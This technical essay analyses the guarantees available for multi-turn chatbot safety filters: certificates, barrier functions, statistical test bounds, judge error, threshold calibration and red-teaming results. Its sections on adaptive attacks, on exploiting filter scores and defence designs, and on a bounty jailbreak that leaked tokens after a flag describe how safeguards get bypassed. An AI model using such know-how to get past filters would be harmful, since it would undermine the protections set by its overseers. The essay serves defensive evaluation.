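False alarms in real conversations tend to cluster. The history teacher who prepares model essays may set off the filter repeatedly, while most pupils never do. Clustering reduces the number of conversations the filter interrupts, but makes the chatbot nearly unusable for some people. A filter that rereads the transcript can add to the clustering by flagging the same innocent sentence at every later turn.

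A rate measured on whole conversations accounts for such clustering. Mishra and colleagues ran their small neural network on about 1,000 harmless ShareGPT conversations with 2 to 16 user turns. It flagged 11.6% of them with a threshold chosen on the original synthetic sessions and 20% with one chosen on the reworded sessions. If a filter's errors were independent and it wrongly blocked 1.4% of turns, it would flag 20% of harmless 16-turn conversations.

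To interrupt fewer than 1% of harmless 50-turn conversations, a developer needs a false alarm rate of about 0.02% per exchange. Raising the threshold to reach that rate would lower $p$, but long conversations also need a higher $p$.

### A certificate for several turns

Liu, Chong and colleagues try to improve on $p^k$ by making assumptions about how conversations develop. They represent the conversation after turn $t$ by a state $s_t$, an embedding of the whole history, and classify each state as safe or unsafe. At each turn, the attacker may send any message within a fixed number of character edits of a reference message. They want to bound $\rho_k$, the lowest probability, over all such attackers, that the first $k$ states are all safe. They apply the method to language models without a filter, but it could also describe a model and filter together.

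They first assume that conversations stay in one region of the state space for several turns and only occasionally move to another. They call these regions modes and find them by clustering 500 harmless conversations. Each mode has a worst-case probability $\rho^{\text{in}}$ that the next state is safe and still in the mode. Each possible move between modes has a worst-case probability $\rho^{\text{tr}}$ that the next state is safe. They multiply these probabilities along the worst possible route and call the result the compositional bound. In their example, a 20-turn conversation has 17 turns at 0.98 and three moves at 0.7, so the bound is $0.98^{17} \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.24$, compared with $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ from plain multiplication.

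The second assumption is safety persistence. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the distance from a safe state $s$ to the nearest unsafe one. A system is $(\alpha, \beta)$-persistent if, from every safe state and against every permitted attacker, the next state $s'$ satisfies

$$P\big[\,s' \text{ is safe and } \Delta(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\Delta(s)\,\big] \ge \beta.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, a turn may use up at most a fifth of the remaining distance. It follows that $\rho_k \ge \beta^k$. A third bound combines modes and persistence.

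The table compares the bounds with the share of 100 test conversations in which every turn was safe. In one test, the researchers made random character edits. In the other, they also escalated from a harmless question to a harmful request.

| Model | Turns | $p^k$ | Reported certificate | Measured, edits only | Measured, escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 88% | 78% |
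| GPT-4o | 10 | 20% | 32% | 73% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 42% | 51% | 85% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 18% | 28% | 70% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 29% | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 1% | 2% | 30% | 22% |

The newest of the six models in the study came out in 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The method could still be useful for newer models if the mathematics were right.

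### Checking the certificate

Anyone can check the bounds against the definitions, and persistence fails the check immediately. Whenever the next state is safe and has kept enough distance, it is safe. The probability of the first event therefore can't exceed the probability of the second, and this is true for every state and every message. Since $p$ is the lowest probability that the next state is safe, it follows that

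$$\beta \le p \quad\text{and hence}\quad \beta^k \le p^k.$$

$\beta$ can never exceed $p$, so persistence never gives the improvement over plain multiplication that Liu, Chong and colleagues claim for $\beta > p$. In their example, $\beta = 0.98$ guarantees 90% safety for five turns, while $p = 0.9$ guarantees it for only one. But if $\beta$ is 0.98, then $p$ is at least 0.98 too, and plain multiplication also guarantees 90% safety for five turns.

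The combined bound has a similar problem. For a route with $\tau$ moves between modes, it multiplies $\beta^k$ by the compositional product, after dividing each of the $k-\tau$ factors for turns within a mode by $\beta$. The powers of $\beta$ cancel except for $\tau$ of them:

$$\text{combined bound} = \beta^{\tau} \times \text{compositional bound}.$$

Since $\beta$ is at most 1, the combined bound can't be higher than the compositional one. Yet for Llama 2 the paper reports a combined bound of 36% and a compositional bound of 34% at five turns, and 13% and 11% at ten. These results are impossible if both calculations used the same estimates. The printed algorithm wouldn't produce them either. It starts every mode that doesn't contain the first state at 0 and then repeatedly takes minimums, so its combined bound is 0 whenever such a mode exists.

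The compositional bound is valid if the modes don't overlap and the estimates cover every message the attacker may send. But the example in which it doubles the guarantee contradicts the definitions. The probability $p$ covers all permitted messages, including those that move the conversation to another mode, so a move can't be safe with probability 0.7 if $p$ is 0.9. Modes can improve on $p^k$ if the conversation starts in a safe mode and takes several turns to reach a dangerous one. If it starts in the most dangerous mode, the bound is no better than $p^k$.

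The estimates are also a problem, because each bound requires the worst case over all states and permitted messages, while Liu, Chong and colleagues use an average, the share of safe replies to 100 randomly edited prompts. If one permitted edit in 1,000 always produced a harmful reply, the worst-case chance of a safe reply would be 0, but 100 random edits would miss the harmful one about 90% of the time. An attacker needs only one edit that works, and a 48-letter request has more than 10 trillion variants with five letters replaced.

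Even a correct certificate would cover only these edits. In their main setting, Liu, Chong and colleagues allow an edit distance of five characters, which covers a few typing errors but not a reworded request. They acknowledge this limit and note that measured safety under escalation still exceeded the certificate. But they wrote the escalating messages in advance, so the attack didn't adapt to the replies. They also cite X-Teaming, an automated attack that succeeds against leading models 96 to 98% of the time. That leaves 2 to 4% of conversations safe, well below the safety rates certified for GPT-4o.

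The measured values are also hard to interpret. The researchers put harmless filler before the escalation in conversations of more than five turns, yet GPT-4o's measured safety fell from 78% at five turns to 62% at ten. The filler may have weakened the model's refusals, or the detector may have mislabeled harmless replies. The detector labels a reply unsafe if it contains a phrase such as "how to make" and no refusal, so a cake recipe could count as a failure, and such mistakes would accumulate over longer conversations.

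Persistence could still help in a different form. Both $p$ and $\beta$ have to hold for every safe state, including those on the edge of danger. Let $\beta(d)$ instead be the persistence probability for states at least a distance $d$ from danger. A conversation that starts at distance $d_0$ then satisfies

$$\rho_k \ge \beta(d_0)\,\beta\big((1-\alpha)d_0\big)\cdots\beta\big((1-\alpha)^{k-1}d_0\big).$$

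The first factors can exceed $p$ because they leave out the most dangerous states. But with $\alpha = 0.2$, the guaranteed distance falls to about a third of its starting value after five turns, so later factors may not exceed $p$.

### Sets that a conversation cannot leave

Control engineers use distance from danger more strictly. A car 10 metres from a wall hasn't crashed, but if it is heading for the wall at 20 metres per second, it can't brake in time. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set of states than "not crashed", such as "far enough from the wall to brake", that the car never leaves once it is inside. This property is called forward invariance, and *ShieldNN* (2020) uses barrier functions to prove it for a filter on neural networks that steer vehicles.

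A barrier function $b$ assigns a number to every state, and $b(x) \ge 0$ only if $x$ is safe. For a system that moves in steps, a sufficient condition is

$$b(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,b(x_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

If $b$ starts at or above zero, it stays there, because after each step it is at least $1-\alpha$ times its previous value. This resembles persistence with $\beta = 1$. Since $1^k = 1$, the guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of steps grows. The hard part is proving that the condition holds for every state in the set and everything the user might do.

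A chat filter can always refuse immediately, whereas a car takes time to stop. A gateway can therefore keep every conversation in the safe set without predicting anything if it holds each reply until the output filter has checked it, provided that the filter detects harm. Prediction becomes necessary when a filter judges the user's message before the model has replied, or when developers want to stop an escalation several turns before it succeeds.

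Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, built a filter of this kind. One network updates a hidden state from the embedding $u_k$ of each user message,

$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k), \qquad x_0 = 0,$$

and another predicts the embedding of the reply. A third network, $h(x_{k-1}, u_k)$, estimates how harmful the reply to the new message would be. A judge model grades replies from 1 to 5, and only 5 counts as unsafe. The score $h$ is the predicted probability of a 5 minus that of the most likely safe grade. The filter blocks the message if $h + \eta \ge 0$, where a larger margin $\eta$ makes it stricter.

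The barrier function is the worst score that any possible next message could produce:

$$\phi_k(x) = \max_u h(x, u) + \eta.$$

Here, negative values are safe. By the theorem, the conversation stays safe if, at every turn, $\phi_k$ is negative for the current state and $\phi_{k+1}$ is negative for every state the next message could lead to.

### What learned dynamics must get right

The proof assumes that the score is correct, and therefore that a reply is safe whenever a safe grade is more likely than a 5. That inference isn't justified even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated. If the predictor assigns a probability of 40% to a 5 and 45% to a 4, then $h$ is negative and, with $\eta = 0$, the filter passes the message, although 40% of such replies would be unsafe.

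The state also has to follow the real conversation, but $f$ takes only the user's messages as input. Two conversations with the same user messages and different replies therefore get the same state, even if only one of the replies contained half an essay. Hu, Robey and Liu assume that replies to the same messages have consistent embeddings. This is a strong assumption because the model's replies are partly random.

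Errors in the state can also grow. Suppose that $f$ is wrong by at most $e$ in a single turn and magnifies an existing error by at most a factor $\lambda$. After $k$ turns, the error can be as large as

$$e\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{k-1}).$$

With $\lambda = 1.2$, the bound on the accumulated error is $26e$ after ten turns. A sound proof would have to show that the barrier stays negative by a margin larger than the effect of this error. The bound $e$ would also have to hold for every message an attacker could write, but training minimises the average error on collected conversations.

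Finally, the theorem takes a maximum over all possible next messages, which nobody can compute. Hu, Robey and Liu assume for the proof that the attacks in their data already contain the worst message at each turn. In use, their filter checks only the message that arrives. This makes it a session-level input classifier with a threshold, and its guarantee depends on how well it classifies.

If these assumptions held, no attack would succeed. The table shows how often three multi-turn attack methods succeeded without and with the filter at $\eta = 0.001$, and how often the system refused harmless prompts.

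| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26% | 72.5% → 32.5% | 0.4% → 2.6% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% → 4% | 35% → 15% | 32.5% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% → 11% | 37% → 30% | 25% → 13.5% | 3.5% → 7.4% |

The filter clearly helps, and it works on models other than GPT-3.5, which supplied its training conversations. It also works against some attacks it wasn't trained on. When the researchers left ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of the training data, the filter still reduced their success rates against Llama 3 8B from about 40% to 17.5% for ActorAttack and 15% for Opposite-day.

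However, the strict setting blocked more than a quarter of GPT-4o's correct answers on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, which lowered the model's score from 87% to 63%. If the filter had an independent 28% chance of blocking each of a pupil's revision questions, it would interrupt 63% of conversations within three questions. With $\eta = 0$, the score was 85%, but Crescendo still succeeded 48.5% of the time.

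Researchers can verify barrier functions for simpler systems. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) uses known equations of motion and divides the state space into cells, for example in a 320 by 320 grid. A verifier bounds the barrier function in each cell. For a vehicle model, the method certified a safety probability of 87%. Hu, Robey and Liu's state has 768 dimensions. Even halving each dimension would give about $10^{231}$ cells, and the result would still apply only to the learned dynamics.

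### Steering inside the model

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, apply barrier functions to the model's activations while it writes. They train classifiers to separate the activations of safe and unsafe replies. If the activations at some token are on the unsafe side, the method changes them as little as possible while satisfying

$$\nabla b(h)^\top u + \alpha\, b(h) \ge 0,$$

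where $h$ now stands for the activations and $u$ for their change per token. The steering program can set the activations directly, so it doesn't have to predict what a user will do next. But because it works on the model's activations, it isn't an independent safety filter.

The theorem also guarantees only that the barrier condition holds under an approximation in which the activations move in a straight line for one token. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the setting in the main experiments, the condition requires a violation to shrink by only about 1% per token, so it could take 69 tokens to halve. Tran and colleagues state that they have no strict worst-case guarantee for the text.

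In their tests, the method did much better than the theorem requires. It reduced the average success rate of nine fixed attacks to between 0% and 1.3% on four models. Results varied widely against an attack that adapts to the defence. The attack's success rate fell from 72% to 1.6% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 70% to 53% on Gemma 2 9B. On the small model Qwen2 1.5B, strengthening the steering by raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.1 cut this attack's success rate from 25% to 13%, but increased the share of harmless prompts that the model refused from 29% to 60%.

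## What can a sample of test conversations establish?

Testers can avoid having to carry a guarantee from one turn to the next by testing whole conversations. They draw conversations at random, run each through the complete application and count those in which something harmful reaches the user. From that count they can calculate a statistical upper limit on the share of harmful conversations, without assuming anything about how the model or the filter works. But the limit applies only to conversations drawn in the same way, so it doesn't cover those of attackers, who choose them differently.

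### The exact binomial interval

Suppose each test conversation ends in harm with the same unknown probability $q$, independently of the others. If testers see $x$ failures in $n$ conversations, the upper bound $\bar q$ is the value at which so few failures would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}\,\bar q^{\,i}(1-\bar q)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a bell-curve approximation, so the confidence is at least 95% for every sample size. With no failures, only one term remains:

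$$(1-\bar q)^n = 0.05, \qquad \bar q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If testers sample 1,000 conversations and find no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.30%. That still allows about 3,000 harmful conversations in a million. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million conversations without a failure. A single failure in 1,000 conversations raises the bound to 0.47%, and five raise it to 1.05%.

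These are one-sided bounds. Nazeri and colleagues use two-sided bounds, which assign half of the 5% error probability to a lower bound and give an upper bound of 0.37% for the same 1,000 test conversations with no failures. So two papers can report different limits for identical results.

$n$ must count only cases in which the error could occur. If a test contains 200 harmful conversations and 9,800 harmless ones, the bound on the miss rate uses $n = 200$. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) computes its bound on missed attacks from the malicious examples alone.

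### Why the conversation is the unit

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, ran 500 fixed three-turn conversations on each of eight language models. In each conversation, a user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it alone, asks for help with medication and then follows up twice. A judge model rated 26.4% of the first replies unsafe, 63.0% of the second and 53.1% of the third. The average was 47.5%, but 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. If the safety of each reply had been independent of the others, about 87% of conversations would have contained one. The rates for the three turns are compatible with any share from 63% to 100%, so testers have to count the conversations that contain an unsafe reply.

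Counting turns also overstates the evidence. Suppose testers run 100 conversations of ten turns each and find no harm. If they treat the turns as 1,000 independent cases, they get an upper bound of 0.30% on the harm rate per turn. But if 2% of conversations begin in a way that makes every reply harmful, the true rate per turn is 2%, and a sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing none of the bad ones. The correct bound from 100 conversations is 2.95%, which allows for a true rate of 2%. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026), a paper on reusing stored replies, counts conversations in one of its bounds for the same reason. It notes that the bound can't be improved if turns within a conversation may depend on each other in any way.

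Sometimes even whole conversations can't be treated as independent cases. If testers produce 1,000 conversations by rewording 50 scripts, a filter that recognises one script will probably recognise most of its variants, so the sample provides little more information than 50 independent cases. Jamil and Schmitt's 4,000 conversations share 500 scenarios. To account for this, they used a bootstrap, resampling the scenarios 5,000 times while keeping all eight models' conversations on each scenario together, and measured how much the results varied. A bootstrap can't measure uncertainty when a test finds no failures, because every resample also contains none and the resulting interval has zero width.

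### Stopping early and reusing cases

The binomial calculation assumes that testers fixed the number of conversations in advance. Suppose they want to show that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, which takes 299 conversations without a successful attack. If one attack succeeds, they may be tempted to continue to 473 conversations, where one success is acceptable, then to 628 with two and 773 with three. An application where exactly 1% of attacks succeed passes the first check 5% of the time, but at least one of the four about 11% of the time. With unlimited checks, it would almost certainly pass eventually. Testers who want to look early can plan four checks beforehand and allow an error of 1.25% at each, which keeps the total at or below 5%.

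Reusing the same attacks causes a similar problem. A filter that misses 0.5% of attacks has a 0.67% chance of catching all 1,000 in a test. If developers try 100 such versions on the same attacks, and the versions' errors are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The 0.30% upper bound on that version's miss rate would be false. Dividing the bound's allowed 5% chance of error by the number of versions corrects for the choice and raises the bound to only 0.76%. The correction works only if the developers settled on the versions before they saw the results. If they retrain the filter on the attacks it missed, they need new attacks to test it. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* uses separate sets for writing candidate instructions for the filter, for certifying and choosing among them, and for the final evaluation.

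### Writing down a distribution of conversations

Random sampling requires a distribution to sample from, and nobody has a list of all conversations that attackers might hold. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, constructed distributions for 68 harmful goals involving cybercrime or chemical and biological harm. For each goal, language models wrote 100 related but less harmful questions. The researchers connected any two questions that were similar in meaning without being near-duplicates. A test conversation consists of five questions, each asked with the earlier replies in the history, and four rules determine which questions come up:

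- *Random questions* takes them in no particular order and adds a jailbreak text to each with a probability of 20%.
- *Random path* moves from each question to a connected one.
- *Path to target* does the same but ends with a question close to the harmful goal.
- *Adaptive path* favours questions closer to the goal after an answer and questions further from it after a refusal.

The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each goal and rule, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The table shows the median two-sided 95% interval, across the 40 cybercrime goals, for the share of harmful conversations.

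| Model | Random questions | Random path | Path to target | Adaptive path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse, but the differences between columns matter more here. Random questions with jailbreak texts were the most effective rule against DeepSeek-R1 and the least effective against Claude Sonnet 4. Testers using only that rule would have reported 3–21% for Claude, but the same questions in a different order gave 20–47%. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues also varied the number of questions from one to nine for a single goal, and the bounds for three of five models generally rose as questions were added.

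Nova Premier's low failure rates, which the researchers attribute largely to built-in guardrails, could still leave many harmful sequences of questions. Fifty conversations without a failure give an interval of 0–7%. Five different questions chosen from 100 can be arranged in about nine billion sequences. If testers draw evenly from these, a bound of 7% is compatible with more than 600 million harmful sequences, and an attacker needs only one. The study also computed 1,632 intervals for its six models, so at 95% confidence up to about 80 of them could be expected to miss the true value.

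*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such distributions. Its example program for dialogues draws a first question, then a connected one, then another that hasn't come up yet, and sends each to the model with the conversation history. A conversation counts as safe only if the judge accepts all three replies. The program repeats this $n$ times and computes the Clopper-Pearson interval. Users can set the number of samples, and the paper's program for detecting social bias uses 1,000 at 95% confidence. If no conversation failed, that many samples would give an upper limit of 0.37%, compared with the 7.1% from 50. A second dialogue program, shown for two turns, chooses the next question according to whether the model refused the last one.

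The interval remains valid despite this adaptation, because turns within a conversation may depend on each other as long as separate conversations don't. To keep conversations separate, Lumos requires every outside tool, including the judge, to carry nothing over between runs and to behave the same way throughout. Real applications can easily break these conditions. If an application suspends an account after several blocked messages, and all test conversations use one account, earlier conversations affect later ones. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the conversations before and after the update test different systems.

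Chaudhary and colleagues call this kind of certification the strongest guarantee attainable for real-world deployments, but engineers can give a stronger one for the gateway by proving that it never releases a reply the filter blocked. The researchers' claim may be right for harm in general, but the certificate applies only to the distribution the testers specified, which includes the set of questions, the number of turns, the rule for choosing the next question and the model's settings. In a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, replies sampled with the default settings gave an interval of 94–99% for the probability that nothing leaks. When Chaudhary and colleagues bounded the probability over all possible replies, the average interval for one model, Qwen3 4B, was 52–76%.

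### Failures too rare to count

A model may answer a harmful request safely thousands of times before it complies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model's replies were randomly sampled 10,000 times per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

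Importance sampling estimates such rates with fewer samples. The researchers alter the model's activations so that it produces harmful replies more often, sample replies from this unsafe version, and then correct for the alteration. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives reply $y$, $r(y)$ the probability that the unsafe version gives it, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

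$$\hat q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{r(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

For example, suppose there is only one possible harmful reply, which the original model gives once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives half the time. Each harmful sample from the unsafe version has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 such samples are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate. If testers instead drew 500 samples from the original model, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply at all.

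In practice, the weights vary from reply to reply, and a few large ones can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the unsafe version with the original, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But these estimates have no guaranteed error limit. If the unsafe version hardly ever produces a type of harmful reply that the original does produce, the sample will probably miss that type, and the estimate will be too low.

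The rate of harmful replies to one prompt is also a poor guide to the rate for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful reply. For one request, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would reply harmfully rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. They then used the rates for some rewordings to predict the worst rate among the others, and the predictions were good. However, they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The test therefore doesn't show how good the predictions would be for new users, who may ask about things that no test request resembles.

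### Lower bounds from part of a tree

Nazeri and colleagues avoid sampling error. They treat all possible replies to one prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token, with a probability taken from the model. Multiplying the probabilities along the path to a complete reply gives that reply's probability. A program explores part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. If it finds three, with probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0001 and 0.00002, the probability of a harmful reply is at least 0.00052.

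The program uses the model's activations to guess which branches are likely to lead to harm. A bad guess wastes time but can't make the bound false, because the probabilities come from the unaltered model. If the judge labels the replies correctly, the bound is certain and needs no confidence level. By contrast, when Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's replies at a low-randomness setting, they saw no harmful ones, so the Clopper-Pearson lower bound was zero.

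A lower bound can prove that a system is risky, for example by refuting a claim that harm occurs less than once in a million replies, but it can't prove that the system is safe, because the unexplored branches may contain any amount of further harm. A program that finds no harm returns a lower bound of zero, which is valid for every system.

To prove safety, the program would have to add up the probabilities of harmless replies and subtract the sum from 1, which gives an upper bound on the probability of harm. This doesn't work for replies of ordinary length, because each one is too improbable. If no token has a probability above 90%, no reply of 100 tokens has a probability above $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.000027. Ten thousand harmless replies then cover at most 27% of the total probability, so the upper bound is still at least 73%.

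Testers could apply the method to a model with an output filter by counting a reply only if it is harmful and the filter passes it. Nazeri and colleagues stop following a branch when the beginning of the reply is harmful. With a filter, testers would have to follow each branch to the end of the reply, because a filter that passes the beginning may still block the complete text.

Both methods cover only single prompts and need the probability of each token, which providers of closed models may not supply. In a conversation, the tree would need branches for everything the user might write, and no model supplies the true probability that an attacker will choose a particular message. Angell and colleagues, who say they kept to single prompts because of limited computing power, suggest adding a simulated user. The formula would then multiply the weights of all turns. If the average squared weight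 is 2 per turn and the turns are independent, the average squared weight for a ten-turn conversation is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so 1,000 simulated conversations give about as much information as one direct sample. The estimate would also apply only to people who write like the simulated user.

### When the judge misses harm

So far, a failure has meant a conversation that the judge calls harmful. Let $q$ be the true share of harmful conversations, $m$ the judge's own miss rate and $f$ its false alarm rate. The share that the judge flags is

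$$j = (1-m)\,q + f\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{j-f}{1-m-f}.$$

Suppose the judge misses 10% of harmful conversations and never raises a false alarm. If it flags none of 1,000 conversations, the bound on $j$ is 0.30% and the bound on $q$ is 0.30%/0.9, or 0.33%. Testers usually have to estimate the miss rate from a sample too. If the judge missed 10 of 100 conversations that people had found harmful, its true miss rate could be as high as 16.4%, which raises the bound on $q$ to 0.36%. The bounds on $j$ and the miss rate may each fail 5% of the time, so confidence in the bound on $q$ falls to 90%.

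These corrections are small because they assume that the judge misses the same share of every kind of harm. In this test, however, the judge's errors matter only for conversations that got past the filter. If the filter and judge are similar language models, wording that misleads one will often mislead the other. If the judge misses 80% of the harm that the filter misses, the bound rises from 0.30% to 1.5%. If the judge misses all of that harm, the clean test establishes nothing. Testers therefore need people to read a random sample of the conversations that neither the filter nor the judge flagged, and the size of that sample limits what the testers can conclude.

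When harm is rare, most of the judge's flags are mistakes, as are most of a filter's. At a false alarm rate of 1%, 10,000 conversations produce about 100 false flags, which people can check by hand, but several million conversations produce tens of thousands.

Two physicians labelled 1,200 of the replies in *TAF-MED*, and the judge agreed with their final labels 94.3% of the time. The 5.7% disagreement makes little difference to a finding that 71.6% of conversations contain unsafe advice. But with that much disagreement, the same judge couldn't be used to show that a rate is below 0.3% unless people rechecked its labels.

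### Calibrating a threshold

Testers can also use a sample to choose the filter's threshold. Conformal calibration does this for any classifier, however inaccurate. They collect $n$ harmful conversations and record the highest score that the filter gives to each before the harm reaches the user. With the scores in ascending order, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, and a target miss rate of $\alpha$, they take

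$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

and have the filter block every conversation that scores $s_{(k)}$ or more. With 199 harmful conversations and a target of 5%, $k$ is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

The proof requires the new harmful conversation to be exchangeable with the 199 old ones, meaning that every order of the 200 is equally likely. The new conversation's score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The filter misses the conversation only if its score is among the lowest ten, which has a probability of at most 10/200, or 5%. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but the threshold may then be so low that the filter also blocks most harmless conversations.

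The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that testers might have collected. With the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, the true miss rate is above 5% for nearly half of those sets. *COIN* (2025), a method for deciding which of a model's answers to release, instead chooses a threshold whose Clopper-Pearson bound stays below the target. To be 95% confident that the filter's miss rate is at most 5%, testers would have to set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, which would cause more false alarms.

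An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption of exchangeability. Suppose a pupil prepares 20 versions of her attack, each of which would be exchangeable with the calibration conversations if she used it alone. She tries them until one succeeds. If the filter has a 5% chance of missing each version, independently of the others, her chance of success is 64%. The version that gets through has one of the lowest scores of the 20, whereas the calibration conversations were not selected for low scores. A pupil who learns from each refusal will need fewer attempts.

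If testers collect attacks from such pupils and recalibrate, they don't restore the guarantee, because the pupils wrote those attacks against the old threshold and will write different attacks against the new one. Testers could instead treat each series of 20 attempts as one case and calibrate on its lowest score, which would give a valid guarantee for new series produced by the same fixed procedure.

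The assumption is more plausible for false alarms. Most pupils with harmless questions don't study the filter, and their conversations next week will resemble this week's, so the school can calibrate the false alarm rate on its own traffic. It should repeat the calibration before the exams, when pupils start asking for different things.

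## What do attempts to break a filter establish?

A random sample of conversations can't represent attackers, because attackers search for the conversations that a sample is likely to miss. In red-teaming, people or programs do this searching and report what worked. One success disproves the claim that nobody can break the filter, but failed attempts show only that these testers didn't break it with the access and time they had.

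Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences. The developers of most of these had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The developers' figures were accurate for the attacks they had used, which came from fixed lists of old attacks or from general-purpose attack programs with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

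A successful attempt to break a filter disproves only the claim that it contradicts. If a school says that no pupil can get an essay from its chatbot, one essay refutes the claim. But a pupil who gets an essay after three weeks of trying doesn't refute the claim that getting one takes longer than writing it.

### What a test has to specify

Suppose the school reports that 50 pupils tried for a week to get an essay out of the chatbot and all failed. How much this establishes depends first on the threat model. If the pupils could only type messages, for example, the result doesn't cover forged assistant turns.

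The outcome of an attempt also depends on feedback. A pupil who sees the filter's score can tell whether a change of wording brought her nearer to the threshold, which she couldn't tell from a refusal alone. Nasr and colleagues gave their attack program the scores and verdicts of four filters that look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or web page for the model to read. The program succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% against the fourth. People with much less feedback also got past these filters, so hiding the scores wouldn't have been enough to protect them.

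Attackers may also know how a defence works, or find out later. MELON, another of the 12 defences, detects injections by running the model a second time on a different task and comparing its actions in the two runs. The attack program succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about this design and 95% of the time with it. Testers should therefore know the design of the defence they are testing.

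An attacker's skill is harder to specify. Nasr and colleagues held a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the attack program succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. A typical participant may still have been much worse than the program.

The number of turns matters too. *Constitutional Classifiers* and most later work on filters allow long conversations, but in 2024 researchers still tested most defences with single-turn attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared expert testers, who held whole conversations, with six automated attacks on four defences. The experts succeeded much more often. Their 537 successful conversations contain 2,912 prompts, or about five each. But the comparison doesn't show how much the extra turns contributed, because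 the experts were also human rather than automated.

Finally, testers have to decide beforehand what counts as a success. If only a complete essay counts, they will record an attack as failed even when the pupil gets four of the essay's five paragraphs.

Some filters do withstand attackers who adapt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences with a program that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds, based on the system's answers. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary application code checked the replies. This check had an easier task than most chat filters. Its developers knew what to look for because the testers had planted the secrets, whereas nobody can list every essay that a chatbot might write.

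### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed red-teaming results for several versions of its filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used language models to write example requests and replies for each kind, along with translations, paraphrases and disguised versions, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples. At each token, the output classifier predicts whether the complete reply will be harmful, so the application can stop the reply partway through.

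Sharma and colleagues mainly aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They argue that someone without training would need many reliable, detailed answers to make a weapon, so a trick that works once is much less dangerous.

Testers in a bounty programme tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, but nine contained answers that detailed to more than six.

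The attack in one report seemed to succeed on all ten, until the researchers found that the classifier had flagged the reply as harmful but the application code around it had still released up to 128 tokens after the flag. A proof about the gateway rules out this kind of fault.

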